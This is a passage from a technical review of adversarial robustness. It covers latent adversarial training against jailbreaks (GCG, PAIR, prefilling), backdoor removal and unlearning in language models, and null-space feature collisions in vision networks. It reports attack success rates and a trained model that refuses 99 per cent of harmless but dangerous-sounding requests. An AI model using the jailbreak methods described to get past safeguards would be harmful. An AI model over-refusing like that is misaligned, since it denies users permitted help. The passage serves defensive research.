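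The results for language were weaker. On a text classifier, LAT's advantage was about 1 per cent. On Llama-2-7B-chat, LAT removed the same trojans better than training on perturbed embeddings did with one clean dataset, and worse with another. Every method, including LAT, strengthened the trojans under some settings. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreak prompts.

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, trained language models against targeted attacks on their hidden activations. Each training request comes with a harmful reply and a refusal, and the attacker looks for a perturbation that makes the harmful reply likely and the refusal unlikely. The model then learns to refuse despite the perturbation. The attacker perturbs four layers at once, each with its own ℓ2 limit, and only at the positions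 of the request.

The table shows how often text attacks succeeded on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, averaged over three training runs for the trained models. The last column gives the results for refusal training combined with perturbations of both the embeddings and the hidden layers.

| Success, per cent | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
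| Another model rewrites the request (PAIR) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Attacker supplies the start of the reply | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Search for added tokens (AutoPrompt) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Search for added tokens (GCG) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many example dialogues, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training lowered every rate that was still above zero after refusal training. It also lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 63.9 to 61.3 per cent. Because the last column combines two kinds of perturbation, the table does not isolate the effect of perturbing the hidden layers. Sheshadri and colleagues also tried perturbing the embeddings alone on Llama-2-7B-chat, where adding the hidden-layer attacks gave the best average robustness.

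R2D2, an earlier method that trains on text attacks found by token search, needed about 700 times as many passes through the network to train Llama-2, and the resulting model was no more robust to most of the attacks.

Sheshadri and colleagues also used LAT to remove backdoors (also called trojans) without knowing the triggers. They tested five models, scoring responses with a separate model that gives safe answers higher scores. For one trigger, the score was −7.0 before training, −1.3 after ordinary preference training and 2.8 after preference training with LAT. They also applied LAT to unlearning, which tries to remove a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. Retraining on two relevant examples undid an average of 75 per cent of the unlearning without LAT and 60 per cent with it. They tested no model above 10 billion parameters, and found LAT sensitive to the choice of data, layers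 and radius.

Neither paper reports how well the trained models resist activation attacks, since the training was meant to protect against other failures. Gu and colleagues measured this for their own, simpler defence, which trains fragile layers under random perturbations and then partly blends the result with the original model. On held-out cases, the success rate of random perturbations at the most vulnerable layer fell from 60 to 28 per cent on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 36 to 13 per cent on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it fell only from 35 to 30 per cent, and the most vulnerable layer changed from 17 to 14. They did not report the same comparison for gradient-based perturbations, which are the harder test.

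### Fixed radii in different layers and models

Latent adversarial training (LAT) normally uses a fixed radius rather than a relative one. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) applies a radius of 6 to the embeddings and to layers 8, 16 and 24. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies a radius of 2 at four depths in each of three models from different developers.

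A radius of 6 is 60 per cent of the activation's length if that length is 10, and 6 per cent if it is 100. The residual stream usually grows with depth because each layer adds to it, so a fixed radius tends to allow relatively larger perturbations in early layers. Gu and colleagues' budget is 100 per cent of the activation's length everywhere, so we can't compare it with these fixed radii without knowing the activation lengths.

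A perturbation radius can apply to each token position separately or to the whole prompt. If it applies to each position, the total ℓ2 norm of the perturbation across a 100-token prompt can reach ten times the stated radius.

### Where training attacks help most

In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (July 2026) varied the layer and radius of the perturbations. They trained the model to disagree with 66 short statements from personality tests, such as "I insult people", while perturbations pushed it towards agreement. The training data contained no harmful requests. On Qwen3-8B, this training reduced the success of harmful requests and five kinds of jailbreak to almost zero.

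When Merzouk and colleagues perturbed one layer at a time during training, layers 8 to 16 of the model's 36 gave the largest reductions. Perturbing the embeddings or the final layers helped much less. They suggest that middle layers represent traits abstractly, before the model has selected its next words. Perturbing several layers together reached a given level of safety in fewer steps than perturbing any single layer.

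These results measure how useful a layer is for defence. The success rates come from harmful text, with no perturbation of the activations during the test, so they don't show whether an activation attack would do the most damage at layers 8 to 16. Gu and colleagues looked for the most vulnerable layer in other models and found it at layer 9 of 28 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 14 of 28 in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and 17 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These depths are roughly similar, but a layer could be easy to attack and still be a poor place to train, for example if text can't cause anything like the perturbations there.

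Merzouk and colleagues found that a larger ℓ2 radius during training made harmful text less successful, but the benefit clearly diminished beyond a radius of 1. They use a radius of 6 by default and take the plateau as a sign that the exact value is unimportant.

The plateau could also come from the search. Their attack takes 16 steps. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* uses the same radius, the same number of steps and nearly the same layers, with a step size of 0.001. If each step moves each number by at most about 0.001, as common optimisers do, an attack that starts at zero can give a vector of 4,096 numbers a length of at most

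16 × 0.001 × √4,096 ≈ 1.02.

With these settings and a separate limit for each token position, raising the radius above 1 would change almost nothing, because the perturbation would never reach the limit. This is a conjecture, since Merzouk and colleagues may have used a different step size. Reporting the final length of the perturbations would show whether it is correct.

### Does the robustness carry over to text?

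A model that withstands bounded activation attacks may still be vulnerable to text attacks, because replacing a token can move the activations far outside the small ball those attacks search, and PGD may miss harmful points inside it. Whether robustness carries over to text attacks is therefore mostly an empirical question.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give a partial theoretical answer for training on perturbed embeddings. They study linear transformers, simplified language models that learn a regression task from examples in the prompt. After training with embedding radius ε, the model's error when an attacker changes the input examples has an upper bound whose main term is proportional to

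Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴).

The σᵢ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which describe how much it stretches inputs in different directions. The smallest is σ_min and the largest is σ_max. For fixed σᵢ, a larger ε gives a smaller bound. This makes sense because an input change of length ρ moves the embedding by at most σ_max · ρ, so a large enough embedding ball covers every permitted input change.

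The result is weaker evidence about real language models. A lower upper bound does not guarantee a lower error, and training with a different ε also changes the σᵢ. The theory also assumes continuous inputs that can change by small amounts, while a real attacker replaces whole tokens.

Fu and Wang trained six models on embedding perturbations with a radius of 0.05 and attacked them with six text jailbreaks. The success rate fell in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and jailbreak. The table shows the results for one of the jailbreaks, GCG, along with a win rate, which measures how often a judge comparing responses to everyday instructions prefers the model's to those of an older reference model.

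| Per cent | GCG success before | GCG success after | Win rate before | Win rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 76.9 | 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 91.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 86.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 91.1 | 77.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 64.0 | 41.8 |

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) likewise describes earlier work in which training with embedding attacks considerably improved robustness to text attacks. Training on activation attacks therefore does help against text attacks, but the win rates suggest that some of the gain comes from models becoming less helpful in general. Mistral-7B, which lost the most on everyday instructions, also had the largest relative fall in GCG success among the models with a high starting rate. Fu and Wang's modified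 method, which evens out the singular values of the embedding matrix, nearly doubled the win rates of the trained Vicuna and Mistral models while making them slightly less robust, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's win rate to 29.7 per cent.

Merzouk and colleagues also found that a model trained with LAT refused too many harmless requests. On 1,000 harmless requests that sound dangerous, the original Qwen3-8B refused 53 per cent, the version using their own method refused 66 per cent, and a LAT version trained on harmful requests refused 99 per cent. A model that refuses nearly every request that sounds dangerous will resist most jailbreaks, whether or not its hidden layers have become more robust.

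In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's measured resistance to activation attacks predicts its resistance to text attacks. They took 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been trained to unlearn hazardous biology and tried to recover the knowledge with five text attacks, two activation attacks and four attacks that change the model's weights.

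Across 65 models, the success of the activation attacks correlated with that of the best text attack. This evidence is weaker than the number of models suggests, because 64 of them come in sets of eight checkpoints, with each set from a single training method. Correlations with the success of private text attacks from the UK AI Security Institute were weaker, and the clear ones were for pruning weights and fine-tuning on harmless text. The stronger of two fine-tuning attacks gave a cautious estimate of the worst case, matching or beating the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models, while the activation attacks did not give such an estimate.

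Adding LAT to RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the activations for the unwanted subject, did little in this comparison. A model trained with RMU alone scored 26 per cent on a hazardous-biology test, and the best text attack raised this to 34 per cent. With LAT added, the model scored 32 per cent before the attack and 39 per cent after it. The attack raised the score by about the same amount in both cases, although Sheshadri and colleagues had found that LAT made RMU more resistant to relearning.

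The evidence on refusal is even more limited. Che and colleagues tested nine models, eight of them trained to refuse harmful requests. They found no reliable correlation between the success rates of tampering attacks and those of their five text attacks, but nine models are too few to rule one out. The success rates of tampering attacks did correlate well with those of Cascade, a private multi-turn attack.

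## Exact collisions built from the null space of a layer

Most of the attacks so far search for small changes with large effects. An attack can also search for changes, often large ones, that leave a layer's output the same, and each such change gives an exact collision. *Exact feature collisions in neural networks* (Ozbulak, Rao and colleagues, 2026) constructs these collisions with linear algebra, without gradients or trial and error, so its method is a useful check on what gradient search can and cannot find.

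### Collisions before the null-space method

In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an image classifier that can run backwards. It turns an image of d numbers into another list of d numbers, and each list corresponds to exactly one image. For ImageNet, 1,000 of these numbers are the class scores, and the rest do not affect the predicted label. To make a collision, they combined the scores of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image has exactly the first image's scores but looks like the second.

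The classifier's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5 per cent, close to the 28.7 per cent of the standard network VGG19, so the collisions do not come from an unusually poor model. Ordinary classifiers cannot run backwards. For one of these, ResNet-152, Jacobsen and colleagues used gradient search to imitate another image's scores, much as Sabour and colleagues had done, and matched them only approximately. (Ozbulak and colleagues describe the whole method as gradient descent, but that is true only of the ResNet-152 test.)

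Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the problem partly to cross-entropy, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. To test this, they trained invertible networks on handwritten digits with one extra pixel that revealed the class, then removed the pixel. A network trained with ordinary cross-entropy misclassified 57 per cent of the digits, compared with 35 per cent for a network trained with an added penalty for leaving class information in the unused numbers.

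Li, Zhang and Malik (2019), in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, instead used the ReLU function, which outputs zero whether a neuron receives −5 or −10. To collide with a target image, another image therefore has to match only the positive values exactly and keep the others at or below zero. If a layer has d inputs and N of its neurons are positive for the target, with N smaller than d, the colliding inputs form a convex region with at least d − N dimensions.

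This proof concerns exact collisions, but Li, Zhang and Malik's search finds approximate ones. It uses gradients to keep the positive values close to the target's while pushing one chosen neuron as far below zero as possible. Repeating this for different neurons gives several corners of the region, and mixtures of the corners should collide too.

On a small MNIST network, the researchers started from an image of a different digit and found five images that did not look like a 7 but had nearly the same activations as one. The network labelled all 2,000 random mixtures of the five images as a 7, with a confidence that rounds to 100 per cent. At a late layer of VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, all 2,000 mixtures in each test got the target's label. The images being mixed were typically 12 to 24 per cent as far apart as two random ImageNet pictures, but people could hardly see the differences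 between them. The researchers therefore ran another search that could only recombine patches of real photographs. It found images with visible differences, and the network still gave all their mixtures the target's label, with average confidence of 80 to 88 per cent.

Exact collisions in the MNIST network could be constructed without a search. Its first layer maps 784 pixels to 256 activations, so at least 528 independent input directions have no effect on that layer. Ozbulak and colleagues build their method on such directions.

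### The null-space construction

Take a first layer with three inputs and two outputs, with the weight matrix

W = [[1, 0, 1], [0, 1, 1]].

The input x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) gives Wx = (0.2 + 0.3, 0.5 + 0.3) = (0.5, 0.8). The vector (1, 1, −1) is in the null space of W because both rows give 1 − 1 = 0. Adding 0.1 times this vector to x gives (0.3, 0.6, 0.2), and the layer's output is again (0.3 + 0.2, 0.6 + 0.2) = (0.5, 0.8). Adding any multiple of this vector to any input leaves the layer's output unchanged.

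A layer with q inputs and p outputs has at least q − p independent null directions. A fully connected first layer with more inputs than outputs therefore always has collisions, regardless of the activation function that follows it. Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2022) posted an early version of this argument four years before the journal article.

Most image networks begin with a layer that applies one small matrix to every patch of the picture. For these networks, Ozbulak and colleagues find null vectors for a single patch and repeat them across the image, multiplied by a strength β. They can also use a different vector or strength in each patch, for example to change only one part of a photograph.

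The table compares the null dimensions they found with the minimum that follows from the layer's shape.

| First layer of | Numbers in a patch | Outputs per patch | Minimum null dimensions | Null dimensions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 768 | 192 | 576 | 576 |
| AlexNet | 363 | 64 | 299 | 299 |
| ResNet-50 | 147 | 64 | 83 | 84 |
| ViT-Base | 768 | 768 | 0 | 13 |
| DeiT-Base | 768 | 768 | 0 | 1 |
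| VGG-16 | 27 | 64 | 0 | 0 |

DeiT and ViT are vision transformers. The counts mostly reflect the patch size and number of outputs each network's designers chose. When a patch has as many input values as the layer has outputs, the count also depends on the threshold below which a computed value is treated as zero. In *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024) report 2 null dimensions, not 13, for a ViT-Base with the same patch size, although they may have used different weights.

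Four of the ten classifiers that Ozbulak and colleagues examined, including VGG-16, have no null directions in the first layer. They also count null directions in later layers, where VGG-16 has 53,357, and conclude that all the models have "potentially colliding features". The collisions are only potential because a null direction in a later layer gives a collision only if some image produces the shifted activations. Ozbulak and colleagues point out that such an image is guaranteed to exist if the original activations lie in the interior of the set that images can produce. After ResNet-50's first layer, that set has no interior, because it has at most 150,528 dimensions in an 802,816-dimensional space.

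All of these classifiers must still have collisions, because any continuous function from 150,528 numbers to 1,000 sends some distinct inputs to the same output. Finding a collision that first appears in a later layer requires solving nonlinear equations, which calls for a complete solver.

### How exact the collisions are

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a computed null vector is only approximate. Ozbulak and colleagues gave ResNet-50 inputs made only of null vectors, and the largest outputs stayed below about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴. In *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) found that null-space perturbations changed a ResNet-50's output on CIFAR-10 by less than 10⁻¹⁴, even when made 32 times larger. Random noise over the same range of sizes changed the output by 0.12 to 5.0, and adversarial perturbations by 5.5 to 11.3.

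Errors this small require 64-bit arithmetic. Networks usually run with 32 bits or fewer, and a 32-bit number is accurate to about one part in 17 million. At that precision or lower, the outputs of a "colliding" pair may differ in their last digits, though this will hardly ever change the predicted label.

Collisions can also fool tools that use a network's activations to compare images. Ozbulak and colleagues added null-space noise to 100 photographs. As they increased the noise, PSNR, a score based on the differences between pixels, worsened, but LPIPS, which compares hidden activations, stayed at zero even for pictures no longer recognisable. This works only if LPIPS uses the network whose null space supplied the noise. When Chen and colleagues added null-space noise to small photographs, LPIPS gave an average difference of 0.20 rather than zero, presumably because their version of LPIPS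 used another network. Random noise gave 0.30.

### Why gradients have no null-space component

Write the first layer as Wx, and let h stand for everything that follows it, including the loss. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is

∇h(Wx) = Wᵀu,

where u is the gradient of h with respect to the layer's output. For any null vector n,

n · (Wᵀu) = (Wn) · u = 0.

The gradient is therefore perpendicular to every null direction. This holds for any loss that depends on the input only through Wx, so it covers both output attacks and feature-targeted attacks. In the example, u = (1, 2) gives a gradient of (1, 2, 3), and its dot product with (1, 1, −1) is 1 + 2 − 3 = 0.

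PGD with an ℓ2 budget, started at x, never moves in a null direction unless it has to clip pixels to their valid range. Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD follows the signs of the gradient, here (1, 1, 1). Their dot product with the null vector is 1, so the step has a null component, which has no effect on the network. Removing it leaves (2/3, 2/3, 4/3), which changes the layer's output in exactly the same way. The ℓ2 length falls from 1.73 to 1.63, but the largest entry rises from 1 to 1.33, so removing the null component can break an ℓ∞ budget. Chen and colleagues prove that removing it always gives the shortest perturbation, in ℓ2 length, with the same effect on the layer.

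Moving along a null direction never changes the output, so an attacker who wants a wrong label can ignore these directions. If PGD fails on an image, adding a null vector to the result cannot make the attack succeed.

Ozbulak and colleagues combine the two methods by running PGD first and then adding null-space noise within the same ℓ∞ limit, which gives endless variations of each adversarial example. They conclude that the risk is "worse than previously thought", but the number of variations is weak evidence for this. An adversarial example that fools a network by a positive margin still fools it after any sufficiently small change, so there were already infinitely many adversarial examples before the noise was added. The noise also doesn't change the share of images on which an attacker can fool the network at a given ε.

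The paper also does not compare gradient search with null-space search on the same task, so it does not measure how often gradient search misses collisions. The algebra shows that gradient search does miss them when it starts at x and minimises the distance between the new activations and those of x. That distance is already zero at the start, so the search stays at x and never finds the other inputs that collide with it.

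In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) start from a source image and move it step by step towards a picture of something else. At each step, they compute the gradient of the loss for the source's class and remove the part of the move that lies along it, so the loss stays unchanged to first order. A small correction then makes up for any confidence lost because the network is nonlinear.

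On a ResNet-50, the method turned a picture of a goose into what looked like a Scottish terrier, while the network remained highly confident that it was a goose. It also worked on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The method approximately preserves only the confidence in one class, which is far easier than preserving every activation in a layer. But it shows that gradients can help find changes a network hardly responds to, if the search moves perpendicular to the gradient.

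### The nearest collision with a given image

The imitation attack of Sabour and colleagues requires an image that is close to a source x and whose hidden activations match those of a guide t. For a linear first layer, we can calculate the distance from x to the nearest exact match algebraically.

A matching image z must satisfy Wz = Wt, so it has the form t + n for some null vector n. Split the difference t − x into two perpendicular parts, r + s, where s lies in the null space. Then

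‖z − x‖² = ‖r + s + n‖² = ‖r‖² + ‖s + n‖².

The last term is zero when n = −s. The nearest collision is therefore x + r, at an ℓ2 distance of ‖r‖.

In the example, let the guide be t = (0.8, 0.6, 0.1). The difference t − x is (0.6, 0.1, −0.2), its null-space part s is (0.3, 0.3, −0.3), and the remainder r is (0.3, −0.2, 0.1). The nearest collision is x + r = (0.5, 0.3, 0.4), and the layer maps both this point and the guide to (0.9, 0.7). Its distance from x is √0.14, or about 0.37, compared with 0.64 for the guide.

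No first-layer collision with this guide exists within an ℓ2 budget of 0.3, but one does within 0.4, so a search that finds nothing at the larger budget has failed.

Gradient descent would work well on this problem. Its steps have no null component, so they stay in the space that contains r and lead from x toward the nearest collision. But it is slower than the formula, which gives the answer at once. With a step size of 1/3, the activations are still 0.006 from the guide's after ten steps and 0.0001 after 20. In a real layer, some directions may affect the output hundreds of times less than others, and gradient descent would need far more steps to match the guide along them.

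The nearest collision also depends on the norm. For an ℓ∞ budget, the nearest collision in the example is (0.45, 0.25, 0.45), where no number changes by more than 0.25. The ℓ2 solution changes one number by 0.3, so it exceeds an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.27, while the ℓ∞ solution stays within it. Finding the ℓ∞ solution requires solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers can solve exactly. The program can also keep every pixel in its valid range.

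A ReLU can bring the nearest collision closer. Suppose the second neuron subtracts 0.8 before its ReLU. The guide then gives it 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, which the ReLU turns into zero. By the argument of Li, Zhang and Malik, a colliding input now only has to keep this neuron at or below zero before the ReLU, instead of matching the −0.1. This reduces the distance to the nearest collision from 0.37 to 0.33. A network with no collisions at one step can therefore still have them at the next.

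A rough estimate suggests that first-layer collisions between unrelated photographs are well outside an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. For DeiT-Tiny, which takes 150,528 numbers as input, this budget allows an ℓ2 change of at most 12.2. If two photographs differ by a typical 0.3 per number, on a scale from 0 to 1, they are about 116 apart in ℓ2 distance. The first layer keeps 192 of the 768 dimensions in each patch. If the difference were spread evenly over all directions, half of its length would lie in the part that the layer keeps, so the nearest collision would be about 58 away. The true distance is probably larger, because photographs differ mainly in broad areas of light and colour, which a useful first layer is likely to keep.

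At the usual budget, an altered photograph almost certainly cannot collide with an unrelated one at DeiT-Tiny's first layer. The near-matches that Sabour and colleagues found on CaffeNet suggest that collisions at later layers could require smaller changes to the photograph.

### Patches that overlap

A null vector can be repeated across an image if the patches don't overlap. DeiT cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 non-overlapping patches, so each patch can have its own null vector. For DeiT-Tiny, this gives 196 × 576 = 112,896 null directions for the whole image, three quarters of the image's dimensions.

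ResNet-50's patches overlap. Each covers 7 by 7 pixels, but neighbouring patches are only two pixels apart, so most pixels belong to several. A change that doesn't affect the layer's output for one patch may therefore affect its output for the next.

The small example has the same problem. Sliding W along a row of four numbers (a, b, c, d) applies it first to (a, b, c) and then to (b, c, d). The output at the first position is zero only if a = b = −c, and at the second only if b = c = −d. Together these require b = −c and b = c, so all four numbers must be zero, and the row as a whole has no null direction even though each position has one.

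In ResNet-50's first layer, each two-by-two block of pixels adds 12 inputs and 64 outputs. The whole layer turns 150,528 inputs into 802,816 outputs, so a null vector for the whole image would have to satisfy more than five times as many equations as it has entries. Chen and colleagues conclude that a convolutional layer with more outputs than inputs has no null space if its filters are linearly independent and at least as wide as the spacing between patches. They also varied the spacing in several CIFAR-10 classifiers, and the null space disappeared once the outputs outnumbered the inputs.

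Their proof does not fully settle the question for ResNet-50 because it assumes that the matrix for the whole convolution has full rank. Independent filters make this likely but do not guarantee it, since specially chosen filters could all give zero for the same repeating pattern. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Ozbulak and colleagues tested also has 84 null dimensions per patch instead of 83, so its filters are not quite independent.

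Even so, the claim of exact collisions on ResNet-50 needs better evidence. The proof by Ozbulak and colleagues puts each patch in a row of a matrix and adds the same null vector to every row. When patches overlap, their rows share pixels, so most changes to the matrix do not correspond to any image. The paper does not explain how its ResNet-50 perturbations avoid this problem. The reported error of 10⁻¹⁴ suggests that they worked, unless the researchers measured it on the matrix instead of on an image.

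A published example adds to the doubt. In their supplement, Ozbulak and colleagues apply Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that influence the prediction, to a colliding pair. The highlighted areas match at later layers but differ at the first. Grad-CAM uses only a layer's outputs and the gradient with respect to them, and both should be identical if the pair collides exactly at the first layer. The mismatch could come from the implementation. Running the published network on a saved pair of images would show whether their first-layer outputs match. This doubt does not apply to DeiT-Tiny, whose patches do not overlap.

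### Pixels with limits and whole-number levels

A valid image must also keep its pixels within range. In the supplement, the strength β rises from 8 to 8,192. If the null vectors have length 1, as standard software returns them, a typical entry of a 147-number vector is about 0.08. The highest strength would then change a typical pixel by about 680 levels, but an ordinary image has only 256. Clipping the pixels to the valid range would generally destroy the collision. Chen and colleagues avoid this by penalizing out-of-range pixels when they choose the perturbation.

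Saving the image as an ordinary file also causes a problem, because it rounds each number to one of 256 levels. The rounding error is typically about 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it does not lie in the null space. The saved image may keep its label, but the collision is only approximate. Rounding leaves a multiple of (1, 1, −1) unchanged if the multiplier is a whole number of levels, but null vectors of trained networks rarely have such convenient entries.

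*Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (2026) makes the same distinction. It allows only inputs of −1 and 1 because continuous inputs permit "trivial linear-algebraic collisions".

Exact collisions exist even with rounding. A DeiT-Tiny patch has 768 numbers at 8 bits each, for a total of 6,144 bits, and the layer's 192 outputs at 32 bits each also total 6,144 bits. Some 32-bit patterns represent infinity or an error and never occur as ordinary outputs, so there are more possible patches than possible outputs, and at least two patches must produce the same output. This counting argument doesn't show how to find such patches, and the null-space method doesn't find them either.

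### More null directions do not mean less robustness

Ozbulak and colleagues propose using null-space counts to compare how vulnerable networks are to attack. They say they have not yet tested whether the counts predict vulnerability and that they plan a larger study. Several existing results are evidence against using the counts this way.

First, their own supplement lists 84 null dimensions in the first layer of an ordinary ResNet-50 and 83 in each of three adversarially trained versions. The ordinary ResNet-18 has 90 and the trained ones have 83 or 84, while both versions of VGG-16 have none. Adversarial training greatly changes how often attacks succeed but hardly changes these counts. This is unsurprising, because the first layer of these ResNets maps 147 inputs to 64 outputs and so must have at least 83 null dimensions.

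*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives a theoretical reason why the size of a linear classifier's null space does not determine how sensitive the classifier is to small changes. Sensitivity depends on the matrix's largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. The null space corresponds to singular values of zero, and the largest singular value can be high whether or not any others are zero.

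They also describe a handwritten-digit classifier that first turns every pixel fully black or white. It is very robust to small changes, because most of them leave each pixel on the same side of the threshold. It also has exact collisions everywhere, including pairs in which one image is clearly a 1 and the other clearly a 4.

Liu and colleagues found that training a network to tolerate more null-like changes made it more robust. They searched for noise vectors that barely changed a vision transformer's output when added after the patch layer, then trained the network with that noise. On their smaller network, this raised accuracy under FGSM, a one-step version of PGD, from 13.8 to 26.0 per cent. But training with random noise raised it to 23.2 per cent, so most of the gain did not depend on null-like directions. Adversarial training with PGD raised it to 39.4 per cent but reduced accuracy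 on ordinary images somewhat.

Ozbulak and colleagues' recommendations for reducing collisions are also doubtful. They expect wider networks to have more collisions and suggest using compact ones. In their own table, however, the small DeiT-Tiny has 576 null dimensions in its first layer and the wider DeiT-Base has 1, because a wider first layer has more outputs for the same patch. They also suggest pruning, spectral normalisation and weight decay. Pruning filters leaves fewer outputs, which usually enlarges the null space. Spectral normalisation divides a matrix by a constant, which leaves its null space unchanged. Weight decay shrinks the weights towards zero, which gives no reason to expect fewer null directions.

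The supplement also claims that colliding images do not transfer between networks, because no two ResNets share a basis vector. But two null spaces can overlap even if their basis vectors all differ, since each space contains every linear combination of its basis vectors. For one patch, each of these ResNets has a null space of 83 dimensions within a space of 147, so any two of the null spaces share at least 83 + 83 − 147 = 19 dimensions.

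The overlap between two networks' null spaces is more useful to an attacker when the patches are separate. Any two transformers with DeiT-Tiny's patch size and width share at least 576 + 576 − 768 = 384 null directions per patch. An attacker who knows both networks' first layers can therefore make one image that collides exactly with the original in both networks.

### When a shared label is a mistake

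When null-space noise is weak, the image looks the same and the classifier gives it the same label, as a good classifier should. A collision that keeps the original image's correct label is harmful only if the image's meaning has changed.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, build this condition into their definition. They count an unchanged prediction as an error only if people would now give the image a different label. They exclude images that people cannot label, which rules out the unrecognisable pictures that Ozbulak and colleagues make at high strengths. A confident label for such a picture is still a fault, but the right answer would be "unknown" rather than another class.

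Whether a null-space collision changes what an image shows depends on which part of the image the null space contains. In the invertible network of Jacobsen and colleagues, the numbers that the classifier ignored held almost everything people could see, so the collisions changed the apparent subject completely. The first layer of DeiT-Tiny probably discards mostly fine texture, so an image that combines the part of the guide that the layer keeps with the source's null part would look like a grainy copy of the guide, and the guide's label would be correct. Ozbulak and colleagues do not test this, because they add null vectors to single images rather than combining two.

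Tramèr and colleagues also set a budget, because without one an attacker could pick any image that the classifier already mislabels. They altered handwritten digits by up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, trying to change which digit people saw. Automatic edits changed people's labels in 37 per cent of cases, and edits by hand did so in 88 per cent. They then tested a classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87 per cent of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It agreed with people on 60 per cent of the automatically altered digits and 12 per cent of those altered by hand. The guarantee held, but the original label was no longer right for many of the altered digits.

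## Complete search against gradient search within one budget

The null-space construction finds collisions at a network's first layer. Collisions that first appear deeper are harder to find because they depend on which ReLUs are active, and that changes with the input. A complete verifier can handle these changes and, given enough time, either finds an input with a stated property within the budget or proves that none exists.

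In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) built such a verifier and compared it with PGD on the same classifiers, images and budgets. They searched for inputs that the classifiers mislabel, but their encoding can also be used to search for collisions.

### Turning a ReLU into linear constraints

A ReLU has two linear pieces, one for negative inputs and one for positive inputs, so a linear program cannot represent it. A mixed-integer program can, by using a binary variable a (0 or 1) to choose between the pieces.

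Let z be the number that enters the ReLU and y the number that leaves it. Suppose we know that z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it. The constraints are

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), with a equal to 0 or 1.

- If a = 0, the third constraint gives y ≤ 0, so y = 0, and y ≥ z then means that z is not positive. The last constraint becomes y ≤ z − l, which always holds because z is at least l.
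- If a = 1, the last constraint gives y ≤ z, so y = z, and y ≥ 0 means that z is not negative. The third constraint becomes y ≤ u, which always holds.

The constraints therefore allow exactly the pairs (z, y) that a ReLU can produce.

The bounds l and u on z follow from the budget. A quick method computes them by adding up the smallest and largest contributions that each input to the neuron can make. A slower method gets tighter bounds by solving a linear program for each one. Tjeng and colleagues start with the quick method and use the slower one only where it could help. If the bounds show that z cannot change sign within the budget, the ReLU is stable. It always outputs 0 or always outputs z, so it needs no binary variable.

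The solver fixes some of the binary variables, lets the others take any value between 0 and 1, and solves the resulting linear program. If that program has no solution, the solver can discard every combination that shares those fixed values. In the worst case it still has to try 2ⁿ combinations for n unstable ReLUs.

### Asking for a collision

An ℓ∞ budget adds two linear inequalities per pixel to the program. To find an adversarial example, we also require some wrong label to outscore the true one. To find a collision with a guide t at layer k, we drop everything after layer k and instead require f(x + δ) = f(t), one equation for each activation. The solver may find a suitable δ, prove that none exists in the ball, or run out of time.

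With these equations, a ReLU at the end of layer k needs no binary variables. As Li, Zhang and Malik noted, a colliding input only has to match the guide's positive activations and keep the others at or below zero before the ReLU. Both conditions are linear, so only the ReLUs in earlier layers need binary variables. If k is the first layer, there are no earlier ReLUs, and the problem is a linear program.

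The solver can also search for the smallest τ such that some permitted input matches every activation to within τ. The result would show whether an exact collision exists when PGD stops at a small distance such as 0.003. The solver keeps a proven lower bound on this τ as it runs, and Tjeng and colleagues point out that such bounds remain valid if the solver stops early. A lower bound above zero therefore rules out an exact collision even if the search is unfinished.

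### A collision that gradient search cannot see

For example, a network might have one input x and the feature ReLU(x − 1). The source is 0 and the budget is 2, so x can be anything from −2 to 2. The guide is 1.5, so its feature is 0.5.

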